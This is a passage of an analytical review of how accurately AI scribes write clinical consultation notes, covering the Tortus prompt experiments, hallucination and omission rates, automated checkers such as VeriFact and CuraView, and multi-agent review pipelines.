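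| Experiment | What it tested |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | The company's existing SOAP prompts; 4 adds an instruction to use generic drug names |
| 3 | A prompt in three parts: instructions, template and style |
| 5 | One step lists the facts, and the next writes the note from the list |
| 6, 9, 10, 11 | Notes in fixed fields for a GP record system, with successive changes to the instructions |
| 7, 8 | SOAP notes in the doctor's voice; 8 also asks for important denials and allows "unknown" |
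| 12, 13 | Letters, written from the transcript (12) or from a finished note (13) |
| 14, 15 | A second step that reviews and rewrites the note |
| 16 | A new way of filling in a template |
| 17 | Notes written by clinicians from the transcripts |
| 18 | Notes for visits from ACI-Bench, the public test set |

The study's title refers to language models, but clinicians wrote the notes in Experiment 17. The pooled error rates therefore combine results from different prompts, document types and writers, and are not the exact rates of any one product.

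Asgari and colleagues give counts for five of the versions. Each row below covers 25 notes.

| Version | Hallucinated sentences | Of these, major | Omitted sentences | Of these, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three-part prompt (3) | 9 | 4 | 138 | 24 |
| Revised SOAP prompt (8) | 8 | 1 | 84 | 10 |
| Facts listed first (5) | 54 | 25 | 235 | 47 |
| Fixed fields, first version (6) | 4 | not given | 191 | 61 |
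| Fixed fields, last version (11) | 3 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| Average of all 18 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 95.1 | 15.9 |

### The fact list that made the notes worse

In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into an exhaustive list of the smallest possible facts, written in the third person. The prompt's example lists three separate facts about a man: his age, his sex, and that he "sometimes has trouble sleeping". GPT-4 then wrote the note from this list, using instructions much like those in Experiment 3.

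Hallucinated sentences rose from 9 to 54 and omitted sentences from 138 to 235. This experiment produced 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. The increase is far too large to be due to chance. Tortus did not develop the design further.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of adding a stage, because GPT-4 also no longer had the transcript in its final step. The team did not test a version in which GPT-4 wrote from both the transcript and the list, which would have separated the two effects. The missing transcript probably caused much of the harm, since the fact lists and graphs in the previous section made notes less faithful mainly when they replaced the transcript.

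A list of tiny facts can omit who said what. Suppose a patient wonders whether stress is causing his chest pain, and the doctor replies that it's too early to say. The list may include "the pain could be related to stress" without recording who suggested it. A model writing the assessment from that list could reasonably treat it as the doctor's opinion.

This is only a guess about the mechanism, because nobody counted the errors in the intermediate lists. The 54 hallucinated sentences could have come from false facts in the lists, or from GPT-4 misreading accurate ones. The prompts may also have contributed, because the final step's instructions limit GPT-4 to "the input facts" in one sentence and to "the transcript" in another, although it had no transcript at that point.

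Experiments 14 and 15 come closer to isolating the effect of an added stage. A first prompt produced a note, as in a single-step version, and GPT-4 then received the note and the transcript, with instructions to find errors and return a corrected note. Experiment 14 had slightly fewer major omissions and minor hallucinations than Experiment 8. Experiment 15, which started from the weaker three-part prompt, had fewer major hallucinations and major omissions than Experiment 3.

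Even here, the extra step added new instructions. The review prompt defines a hallucination and lists common kinds, such as a diagnosis or advice that nobody mentioned. Putting the same list in the first prompt might have helped just as much. Experiment 14 also had little room to improve on Experiment 8, which had only one major hallucination.

### Changing the prompt

Major hallucinations fell from 4 in Experiment 3 to 1 in Experiment 8. On its product page, *The Shell*, the company advertises this as a 75% reduction. If the two prompts were equally good, chance alone would split five errors at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. According to the preprint, minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 7, so the total fell only from 9 to 8.

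The drop in omissions, from 138 sentences to 84, is much harder to attribute to chance. It makes sense that GPT-4 left out less, because the new prompt asks for a high level of detail, important denials such as "no fever", and the dose and frequency of every drug.

Asgari and colleagues credit the style instructions and the "unknown" option for the improvement. Although they say they aimed to change only one thing at a time, the prompt for Experiment 8 also used a different template and dropped some earlier warnings, including one against linking conditions to causes that the doctor had not given.

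Experiment 1 is a better baseline for the style instructions, because its template and main instructions are almost the same as Experiment 8's. Experiment 8 had fewer omissions than Experiment 1 and slightly more hallucinations, though most of the additional hallucinations were minor. This is good evidence that the new instructions made the notes more complete, but there is no evidence that they made the notes more faithful.

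In the fixed-field notes, too, the clear gain was in completeness. Over four versions, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, while hallucinations went from 4 to 3.

A prompt can also cause hallucinated findings directly. Experiment 16 had more major hallucinations than Experiment 8, and its prompt includes the instruction "if none are mentioned just say 'No known allergies'". If the doctor never asked about allergies, a model that follows this instruction will record a denial the patient never made. The prompt for Experiment 2 includes a ban on any content not in the transcript, but then an instruction to take the assessment to "the highest level of diagnosis that you can". Asgari and colleagues do not discuss these instructions as possible causes, and their published counts do not show how many errors came from them.

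Another weakness of all the prompt results is that the team developed its prompts by reading the errors in earlier notes, then tested the new prompts on the same consultations. Some of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to those 25 conversations, and picking out the two best experiments afterwards makes the results look even better. Testing on new consultations would have been fairer.

### Two rates with different denominators

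Across all 18 experiments, 191 of 12,999 note sentences contained a hallucination, a rate of 1.47%. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 were clinically relevant but missing from the note, a rate of 3.45%. Asgari and colleagues correctly conclude that omissions are more common, but the percentages understate the difference because a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note. Notes averaged 0.42 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, a ratio of nine to one.

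The denominator of the omission rate also includes greetings, small talk and repeated questions, which a good note would leave out. If 63% of the sentences were irrelevant to the note, as in Schloss and Konam's data, the doctors would have marked about 9% of the relevant sentences as omitted.

The hallucination rate depends on how the note is divided into sentences. With a prompt for short bullet points, "no fever, cough or chest pain" may become three sentences instead of one. If one of the three is false, the rate is a third of what it would be for the single sentence, though the error is the same.

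### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so the more useful figure is the share of notes with at least one hallucinated sentence. If each sentence has the same chance p of being hallucinated, and one error makes another no more likely, a note of n sentences is free of hallucinations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of notes with at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147, this gives at least one hallucination in about 31% of 25-sentence notes (1 − 0.9853²⁵) and about 35% of notes with the study's average of 29 sentences. For major hallucinations alone, p is 84/12,999, or 0.65%, so about 17% of 29-sentence notes would have at least one.

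Errors tend to cluster in the same notes. If a note wrongly records that the breathless woman reported chest pain, it may also list angina in the assessment and a test for it in the plan. That makes three false sentences but only one affected note. Conversations that are harder to summarise and worse prompts also tend to produce more errors per note.

The share of notes affected is smaller if hallucinated sentences cluster in the same notes. The 191 hallucinated sentences could affect at most 191 of the 450 notes, or 42%. If affected notes averaged two each, the share would be 21%, and with three it would be 14%. Asgari and colleagues do not give the number of affected notes, so 31% to 35% is an estimate that depends on the errors being independent.

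Later figures from Tortus show that the tendency of hallucinations to cluster in the same notes varies between products. Khalil's *Hardening The Shell* reports automatic checks of four commercial products on 50 GP consultations. One product averaged 0.66 hallucinations per note. If these had occurred independently, about 52% of its notes would have had no hallucinations, but 66% had none, so some of its errors had clustered. Another product averaged 1.00 per note, and 36% of its notes had none, almost exactly the 37% expected if errors were independent.

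The pooled rate also averages over large differences between versions. The last fixed-field version had 3 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes, so at most 12% of its notes contained one. The version that listed facts first averaged more than two hallucinated sentences per note. If these occurred independently, nearly 90% of its notes would have had at least one.

### A company testing its own product

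All of the study's authors worked for Tortus. Two of them reviewed every annotation and scored the potential harm, so the company made the final decision on what counted as an error and how serious it was. The payment may also have affected the results. Doctors received £5 for checking about 29 note sentences and 110 transcript sentences, and anyone who hurried would have missed errors, making the product look better.

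The study still deserves a fair amount of trust. Tortus used public consultations, published its prompts and reported Experiment 5, a version that failed badly and that a company interested only in marketing could have left out. The affiliation is more of a problem for the claim that the best versions make fewer errors than people.

That claim compares only the major errors in Experiments 8 and 11 with all the errors in an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, who found 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. With minor errors included, Experiment 8 had 0.3 hallucinated sentences and 3.4 omitted ones per note. Both figures are still lower than the earlier study's, but the two studies counted errors differently. In Tortus's own test, the clinicians' notes had slightly more major hallucinations than GPT-4's in Experiment 8 but fewer omissions.

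The consultations were probably easier than real ones. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues gave each actor a card describing one common complaint, such as a urinary infection or a migraine, and asked the doctors to keep to ten minutes. The appointments were remote, so there were few silent examinations for which a model could invent findings. People also typed the transcripts, whereas the best commercial speech recogniser the researchers tried on the same recordings in 2022 had a word error rate of 31%.

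A current model, however, would probably produce far fewer than 54 hallucinated sentences even from a list of facts, since GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4 Turbo in the *KOSMOS* tests. Its notes from the list could still be worse than its notes from the transcript.

The 1.47% figure has nevertheless become a reference point. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists it as the lowest of the reported hallucination rates, which run up to 61.6%. But Khalil reports that in real consultations between September and December 2025, only about 34% of Tortus's notes were free of detected hallucinations before automatic correction. The 2025 study's rate would imply about 65% if errors were independent. The gap may partly reflect harder conversations and a stricter or less accurate checker, since software counted the later errors and doctors counted the earlier ones.

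## Automated detection of false and missing findings

Developers change prompts and models too often to have doctors check the notes every time, as Tortus did, so they mostly rely on software. The simplest scores, ROUGE and concept F1, can miss a reversed symptom or diagnosis.

Suppose a doctor tells a man with a cough that his chest X-ray shows no pneumonia. The reference note reads "Chest X-ray shows no sign of pneumonia. Continue inhaler and return if fever develops." The table shows how two drafts score against this note.

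| Draft | Right diagnosis? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray shows sign of pneumonia. Continue inhaler and return if fever develops. | No | 0.96 |
| No pneumonia on chest film. Keep using the inhaler; come back with any fever. | Yes | 0.36 |

The false draft is the 14-word reference without the word "no", so its precision is 1 and its recall is 13/14. The accurate draft shares five of its 14 words with the reference. Concept F1 does not account for the missing "no", so the false draft gets a perfect score.

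The reference note may be wrong too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 reference notes from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Many were omissions, and a good short note omits a lot. Others were real errors, such as recording a doctor's tentative remark about a bruise as a definite diagnosis.

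### Checking one claim at a time

A checker that compares the note with the conversation doesn't need a reference note. The usual method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the note into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, software finds the passages in the source that are most likely to confirm or refute it.
3. A model judge compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or absent.
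4. Software divides the number of supported claims by the total.

This draft note for the breathless woman from the invented visit contains five claims: "Two weeks of breathlessness on the stairs, with chest pain. Takes digoxin 250 micrograms every morning. Non-smoker. ECG next week."

| Claim | What the transcript contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Breathless on the stairs for two weeks | She says so | Supported |
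| Has chest pain | The doctor asks, and she says she has had none | Contradicted |
| Takes digoxin 250 micrograms every morning | She says so, though she is unsure of the dose | Supported |
| Does not smoke | Nothing about smoking | Absent |
| ECG next week | The doctor arranges it | Supported |

Three of the five claims (60%) are supported. A claim that the conversation contradicts is usually a distortion, and one that is absent from it is usually a fabrication. Splitting the note into claims matters because its first sentence is half right, so no single label would fit it.

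As with Tortus's sentence counts, the score depends on how finely the text is split. If the drug, the dose and the time of day are separate claims, the same note scores 5/7, or 71%. Every claim counts equally, so the invented chest pain lowers the score no more than a wrong appointment date would. Omissions don't affect the score, so the note loses nothing for leaving out her swollen ankles, and a note that said only "ECG next week" would score 100%.

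Any of the first three steps can go wrong. A model can split a sentence into claims that make no sense. For example, one hospital summary listed several tests and then several diseases they had ruled out, and a model produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye. The search can also miss a passage. If it finds the remark that names digoxin but not the later one about the dose, the judge will label a correct dose as absent.

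The third step depends on what the judge accepts as support. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues found that a judge that accepted only explicit statements flagged 35.2% of the claims in notes from 100 consultations. When they let the judge accept reasonable inferences and gave it medical reference material, it flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The similar totals are encouraging, but they don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

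### VeriFact: agreement with clinicians

*VeriFact*, from Stanford University, applies this method to hospital summaries, checking them against the patient's written record rather than against conversations. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested it on summaries for 100 patients from a public archive. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and another that Llama 3.1 70B had generated from the hospital notes.

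The same model splits the summary into claims and the rest of the record into facts, which go into a searchable database. For each claim, VeriFact retrieves up to 50 of these facts, and the model uses them to label the claim. "Not supported" means the record contradicts the claim or only partly supports it, and "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention it. One generated summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a man on a breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, staff had done it for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported".

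The number of facts VeriFact retrieved affected its accuracy more than any other setting. As it rose from 5 to 50, most of the labels that changed moved towards the clinicians' verdict, and performance was still improving at 50. A consultation transcript is much shorter than a hospital record, so a judge can often read all of it, which removes errors caused by incomplete retrieval. But transcripts contain answers such as "no, not really" that can't be interpreted without the preceding question, whereas VeriFact's record facts are complete statements.

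Three clinicians labeled each of about 13,000 statements, and the team used the majority verdict as the standard for evaluating VeriFact. The labeling took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. In the final evaluation, published in *NEJM AI* in late December 2025, VeriFact's best configuration agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%.

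These two figures do not show that VeriFact is a better checker than a clinician, because a majority verdict cancels out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single clinician. The preprint's figures allow a rough correction for this. If each clinician independently gives the correct label with probability p, two clinicians agree on the correct label with probability p². They sometimes also agree by making the same mistake, but rarely enough to ignore here.

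| Unit checked in generated summaries | Agreement between clinicians | Implied accuracy of one clinician | VeriFact's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | about 94% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | about 92% | 92.7% |

By this estimate, VeriFact was about as accurate as a typical clinician on whole sentences and less accurate on atomic claims. The estimate would overstate the clinicians' accuracy if they tended to make the same mistakes.

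High agreement is also easier to reach when most claims are correct. In a sample score sheet from the preprint, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims as supported. If those labels were right, a checker that approved every claim would have scored 90%.

The clinicians rarely agreed on which statements were false, and those are the statements that matter most. Among atomic claims in generated summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was only 34%. Three clinicians who always split two to one would score about the same, because only one of the three pairs would agree. Unanimous "not supported" labels must therefore have been uncommon, so a detector trained or tested on such labels has an unreliable standard for the errors it should find.

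VeriFact did worse on the summaries doctors wrote. Its agreement with the majority on atomic claims was 79.2%, even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. The doctors had used conversations and notes that the archive lacks, so VeriFact couldn't confirm everything they wrote from the record. An AI scribe's note would pose the same problem once a doctor had added examination findings that nobody said aloud.

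### Why model judges miss omissions

VeriFact can't find omissions, because it only checks claims that appear in the text. A developer can instead add a question to the judge's prompt asking whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well this works.

They first had models list the facts in each transcript and used the list to repair the reference note. Then they made copies of the repaired notes and planted one error in each copy. The benchmark has 500 of these copies, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with one added or altered. The main tests used 293 of the omissions, all 202 of the other errors and 112 notes without a planted error.

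Removing a fact from a clinical note proved difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of the attempts to completely remove a fact, 44% failed the team's checks. The benchmark therefore also includes notes where part of the fact remains or another section restates it.

The team tested eight versions of an ordinary judge, which reads the transcript and the note and gives one overall verdict or score. They measured how often each judge rated the correct note above its flawed counterpart, counting ties as half. The rates were 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for omissions, where chance is 50%.

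In real use, the judge has no correct version to compare with, so it has to decide from one note whether to raise a flag. The table shows three of the ordinary judges and two methods that first list the conversation's facts.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, asked only whether the transcript supports the note; yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% |
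| Ordinary judge, also asked about missing facts; yes or no, eight runs combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary judge, also asked about missing facts; score out of 10, eight runs combined | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that lists the facts and checks each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks the facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The second judge catches the most omissions, but it also flags nearly a third of complete notes. The other two ordinary judges flag complete notes almost as often as flawed ones.

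A judge can check "has chest pain" by looking for it in the transcript. The missing ankle swelling leaves no phrase in the note to check, so the judge would have to go through the whole conversation, decide which facts belong in the note and look for each of them there. Asking a model an open question about what is missing doesn't make it do that. Fox and colleagues also cite earlier research on language models in general, which traces the weakness to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Attention needs text to connect to, and there is none where a finding has been left out.

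The pipeline turns the open question into a series of closed ones. One model extracts about 39 important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A judge then checks whether the note records each remaining fact, such as the swelling in the woman's ankles. If a critical fact is missing, the pipeline flags the note and names the fact.

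Giving the judge a list of facts accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller held-out set, an ordinary judge ranked omission pairs correctly 57% of the time. With the fact list, but still giving one overall score, it reached 63%. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 79%.

Averaging those verdicts obscures individual errors. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes a note's average. On the held-out notes, the rule of flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms. Averaging also obscures invented findings. In a note with 40 claims, one invented penicillin allergy lowers the share of supported claims only from 100% to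 97.5%.

The pipeline's lead over ordinary judges depends on the model. In the main tests, the ordinary judges used a GPT model with its reasoning turned off. Fox and colleagues repeated some tests with a Gemini model, which always does some reasoning. When both methods had a false alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions and an ordinary judge caught 16.5%, a gap of 5.6 percentage points.

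The pipeline may also have had an unfair advantage because it begins with a model's list of facts, as did the process that created the benchmark. A cruder fact-listing method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well, which suggests that the advantage was small. A physician who didn't know which method had given which answer agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed, but the physician was an author of the study. The same physician graded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical, and judged only one critical at first but six after seeing more context.

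Both fact-listing methods mostly fail when a fact missing from one part of the note appears in another. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who reads the whole note may still find the fact, so these omissions are probably less dangerous than the others. The pipeline is also poor at spotting fabrications, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list. It would need to run alongside a judge that checks what the note contains.

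### Planted errors and real ones

Real notes have more than one gap each, which changes the results. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error.

| Method | Flagged, with a verified omission | Flagged, with no verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original cut-off | 85.1% | 44.2% |
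| Single prompt, cut-off reset on these notes | 32.2% | 5.2% |

The pipeline found about twice as many facts missing from a real note as from a benchmark note, so it raised both more correct flags and more false alarms. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the verification missed. A buyer still couldn't rely on the benchmark's false-alarm rates and would have to reset the cut-off using its own notes.

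Researchers can plant false findings without changing the note, by deleting the facts that support it from the transcript. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) used this method on clinical dialogues. If someone deletes the breathless woman's remarks about digoxin, for example, the digoxin entry in her note becomes a fabrication. The researcher knows exactly which statement lacks support, and the note contains no clumsy edit that could give it away. But deleting facts produces only unsupported statements, never a denied symptom recorded as present. The study also collected a second set of errors that language models had made on their own while summarising.

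*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) used part of that second set to compare detectors on real and planted errors. Clinical experts had labelled the real errors in summaries of ACI-Bench conversations, and that test contained 82 severe hallucinations and 88 correct statements. Medical students had written the planted errors into clinical notes, and that test contained 328 sentences, half of them false. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for false statements and the F1 for correct ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

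| Detector | Real errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| FaithLens, a general hallucination detector | 0.70 | 0.91 |

All 18 detectors in the study did worse on the real errors than on the planted ones, but the two tests differ in other ways. For the real errors, the detector has to search a long conversation. The planted errors always concern a diagnosis, a treatment or a cause of disease, while the correct sentences are picked at random from the notes, so a detector could raise its score just by noticing the topic. All of the detectors are also much weaker than the best models now available. A stronger model would probably score higher on real errors, but a near-perfect score on planted errors is little help in predicting how much higher.

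Training on artificial errors did not reliably help with real ones. Lamarche and colleagues built a large training set, partly by having a model rewrite correct sentences to contradict their source. After training, Llama-3-8B improved from 0.70 to 0.90 on their own test but fell from 0.54 to 0.52 on the real errors. HallOumi-8B, a model already trained to verify claims, improved from 0.44 to 0.64 on the real errors.

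Planted errors can be very clear-cut. In *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model inserted seven types of error into hospital discharge summaries. It changed aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg, a blood glucose of 96 to 196, pneumonia to tuberculosis, and "no history of diabetes" to "history of diabetes". The other types were wrong times, wrong vital signs and invented events, such as an appendectomy.

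The detector organises each patient's record into a knowledge graph and retrieves the parts relevant to each sentence. It then grades the evidence as strong support, weak support, no support or contradiction. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, it found 90.9% of the contradictions (recall), and 76.5% of the sentences it labelled as contradictions were labelled correctly (precision).

These errors are easier to find than many in AI scribes' notes. When the summary lists 325 mg and the record lists 81 mg, the detector can compare the two numbers. But if a scribe writes "lungs clear" after a silent examination, nothing in the conversation contradicts it. Ye and colleagues also used the same error generator to make the training and test examples, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to that generator. Scribes make other kinds of mistakes, such as recording a doctor's question as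 a patient's answer.

### What false alarms cost

CuraView's precision also depends on how many errors the test contained. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. In the Tortus study, Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. At that rate, 10,000 sentences would give these results:

| | False sentences | Correct sentences | Total |
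|---|---|---|---|
| In the notes | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 132 | 493 | 625 |

Only 132 of the 625 flags are right, or 21%. If r is the share of false sentences that the detector catches, f the share of correct sentences that it wrongly flags, and e the share of all sentences that are false, then

precision = r × e / [r × e + f × (1 − e)]

If the same detector is tested on notes in which a fifth of the sentences contain planted errors, it flags 1,800 of 2,000 false sentences and 400 of 8,000 correct ones. Its precision is then 82%, so about four flags in five are right instead of one in five, only because errors are more common in these notes. Ye and colleagues' 76.5% would fall if errors were rarer in real summaries than in their test.

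The 21% means extra work for doctors on nearly every note. A note of 29 sentences, the average in the Tortus study, would have about 1.8 flags. If each takes half a minute to check against the transcript, checking would take almost a minute per note and offset some of the time the product is meant to save. Doctors who find that most flags are wrong may stop checking them and miss the correct ones. If software rewrites flagged sentences automatically, it could delete or alter findings that were right.

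Cutting false alarms raises precision more than catching extra errors does. If the detector caught every false sentence but still flagged 5% of correct ones, precision would rise only from 21% to 23%. If it still caught 90% of false sentences but flagged only 1% of correct ones, precision would be 57%.

Omissions affect a larger share of notes, so a larger share of flags would be right. Fox and colleagues drew their 261 commercial notes from a collection of 565, of which 87 (15%) had a verified omission. At that rate, 1,000 notes would include 154 with an omission. With the original cut-off, the single prompt would flag 131 of them along with 374 other notes, so about a quarter of its flags would be right. With the reset cut-off, it would flag 50 of them and 44 other notes, so more than half its flags would be right, but it would miss 104 notes with an omission.

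## Adding models that review and rewrite

A pipeline can send a checker's flags to another language model instead of a doctor, and have that model correct the note before anyone reads it. Some systems use several reviewing models, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss.

How much extra reviewers help depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each one misses 40% of the false statements in a note. If three reviewers err independently, 6.4% get past all three (0.4³). If they are copies of one model and always miss the same statements, 40% still get through. Real reviewers probably fall in between. Copies learned the same patterns in training, so if one is prone to write "lungs clear" without evidence, another may well accept it.

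Developers already rely on the optimistic view that adding AI reviewers reduces errors. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which each reviewing model checks and edits the previous one's output, on the grounds that several AI reviewers detect hallucinations better than one. Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025), in *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*, had models debate the errors in medical notes. You, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEmed*, gave two debating agents different sources of medical evidence, which should make shared mistakes less likely.

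In *DERA* (2023), Nair, Schumacher and colleagues, the Curai Health team behind MEDSUM-ENT, had GPT-4 summarise doctor-patient chats. A second GPT-4 agent pointed out discrepancies, and the first accepted or rejected each suggestion before writing a final summary. Physicians compared the first and final summaries of 50 real chats and preferred the final one 90% of the time. They judged that 86% of the final summaries included all the relevant information, compared with 56% of the first ones. But in 18% of chats, they agreed with none of the suggestions that the first agent had accepted. Some of those suggestions may have been unnecessary rather than false.

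Nair and colleagues also had GPT-4 plant errors in 500 of its own summaries and then repair them. For the most heavily altered summaries, the repair raised the score from 66.1 to 93.5 out of 100. The score measured agreement with GPT-4's original summary, so any mistake in the original counted as correct. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could undo planted errors, but not whether it could catch mistakes it had made in the original summaries.

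*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 runs in which groups of agents answered medical questions about text or images. In 16.6% of runs, an agent introduced an unsupported observation, and these often survived into later rounds. In 98.4% of runs, agents at some point repeated their first view instead of going back to the evidence. An automated auditor flagged these problems, and medical experts rejected about a quarter of the flags they checked, so the true rates are probably lower.

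### A panel, a debate and a hierarchy

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single model with three ways of combining several copies of it:

- In the panel, three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
- In the debate, three agents read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and a final agent combines the results.
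- In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three more answer again after reading the proposals, and a final agent writes the answer.

The study tested each arrangement with four models on three tasks of 200 items each. The tasks were answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's hospital discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in the discharge summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues had annotated. Each system had to explain its answer. A model judge split each explanation into atomic claims and checked them. The hallucination rate was the average share of claims with an error.

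That gives 36 comparisons with a single model. The group did the task better in 23 of them, but the hallucination rate changed clearly in only 12. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, across DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B. Chance alone would produce about two clear changes in 36, so most of the 12 are probably real. No arrangement was reliably better than the others.

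Conferring can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. On the exam questions, the panel lowered DeepSeek's rate of claims that a reference contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the rate of claims that no reference could confirm or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%.

All three tasks were question answering or error detection, so applying these results to consultation notes is an inference. An explanation argues for an answer, while a note mostly reports what people said. In the two tasks based on hospital documents, Jang and colleagues counted claims that contradicted the source or each other, but not claims that the source didn't mention. Their count would therefore miss an examination invented in a note. They also didn't count omissions, which matter especially for the panel because the moderator's rule would exclude the breathless woman's swollen ankles if only one specialist noticed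 them.

### More agents, or a different final model

Jang and colleagues then increased each group from three agents to seven, using the models with the lowest and highest hallucination rates of the four. The table shows the share of claims on the exam questions that contained an error.

| System | GPT-5.4-mini, 3 agents | GPT-5.4-mini, 7 agents | Llama-3.2-3B, 3 agents | Llama-3.2-3B, 7 agents |
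|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 13.1% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 14.8% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| Hierarchy | 13.6% | 15.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 15.3%, and Llama working alone had a rate of 29.7%. Adding more agents made little difference, and five of the six rates went up slightly.

Replacing one model had a much larger effect. In the hierarchy, the team kept the six earlier answers fixed and changed only the model that wrote the final answer. The rates below are for claims that a reference or source document contradicted.

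| Model for the six earlier answers | Final model | Exam questions | Questions on discharge notes | Finding unsupported text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8% | 12.9% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 2.1% | 12.3% |

The rate was high only when the weak model filled both positions. The final model also receives the original question and source, so a strong model can ignore bad proposals. A weak final model can still do well if it copies good ones. But on the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, about the same as when it was first given six answers from Llama, so a developer who can afford the stronger model gains nothing here by running six weaker ones first.

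### Showing a model its own errors

Every group in the study includes a model revising text that a copy of itself wrote. To test self-revision directly, Jang and colleagues gave each model a list of the false statements from its own single-model explanations and had it answer those items again. The table compares the average change in hallucination rate from self-revision with the average change from working in a group, in percentage points.

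| Model | Working in a group | After seeing its errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.7 | +0.3 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. That fits the idea that a group helps only if its model can act on a correction, but four models are too few to establish it. A model in a group must also find the errors, which the models in this experiment didn't have to do.

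The feedback may explain only part of the improvements. The team re-ran only the items with a flagged error, and some of those errors probably occurred by chance and would have disappeared on a second attempt without any feedback. The team reports no run in which the models answered again without the list. They also turned off the random variation in the models' word choice for the second attempt, which may also have helped. Llama's result is more informative than the others because it failed to improve even with these advantages.

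### Rewriting only the flagged text

Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, tested a pipeline that corrects selected sentences, using hospital records and a set of 1,473 doctor-patient conversations. It has five steps:

1. Software scores the source's sentences and keeps a fixed share of them.
2. A language model drafts a summary from the shortened source.
3. A detector flags draft sentences that the full source doesn't support, or that the model wrote while drawing little on the source.
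4. The model rewrites the flagged sentences, using the shortened source.
5. A controller decides whether to run another round.

The formula in the first step adds up a sentence's attention weights, which express how much each word piece draws on the others, and divides the total by the number of pieces and the number of parallel attention calculations. Because each piece's weights add up to 1 in each calculation, every sentence gets a score of exactly 1. Either the working software computes something else or the choice of sentences is arbitrary.

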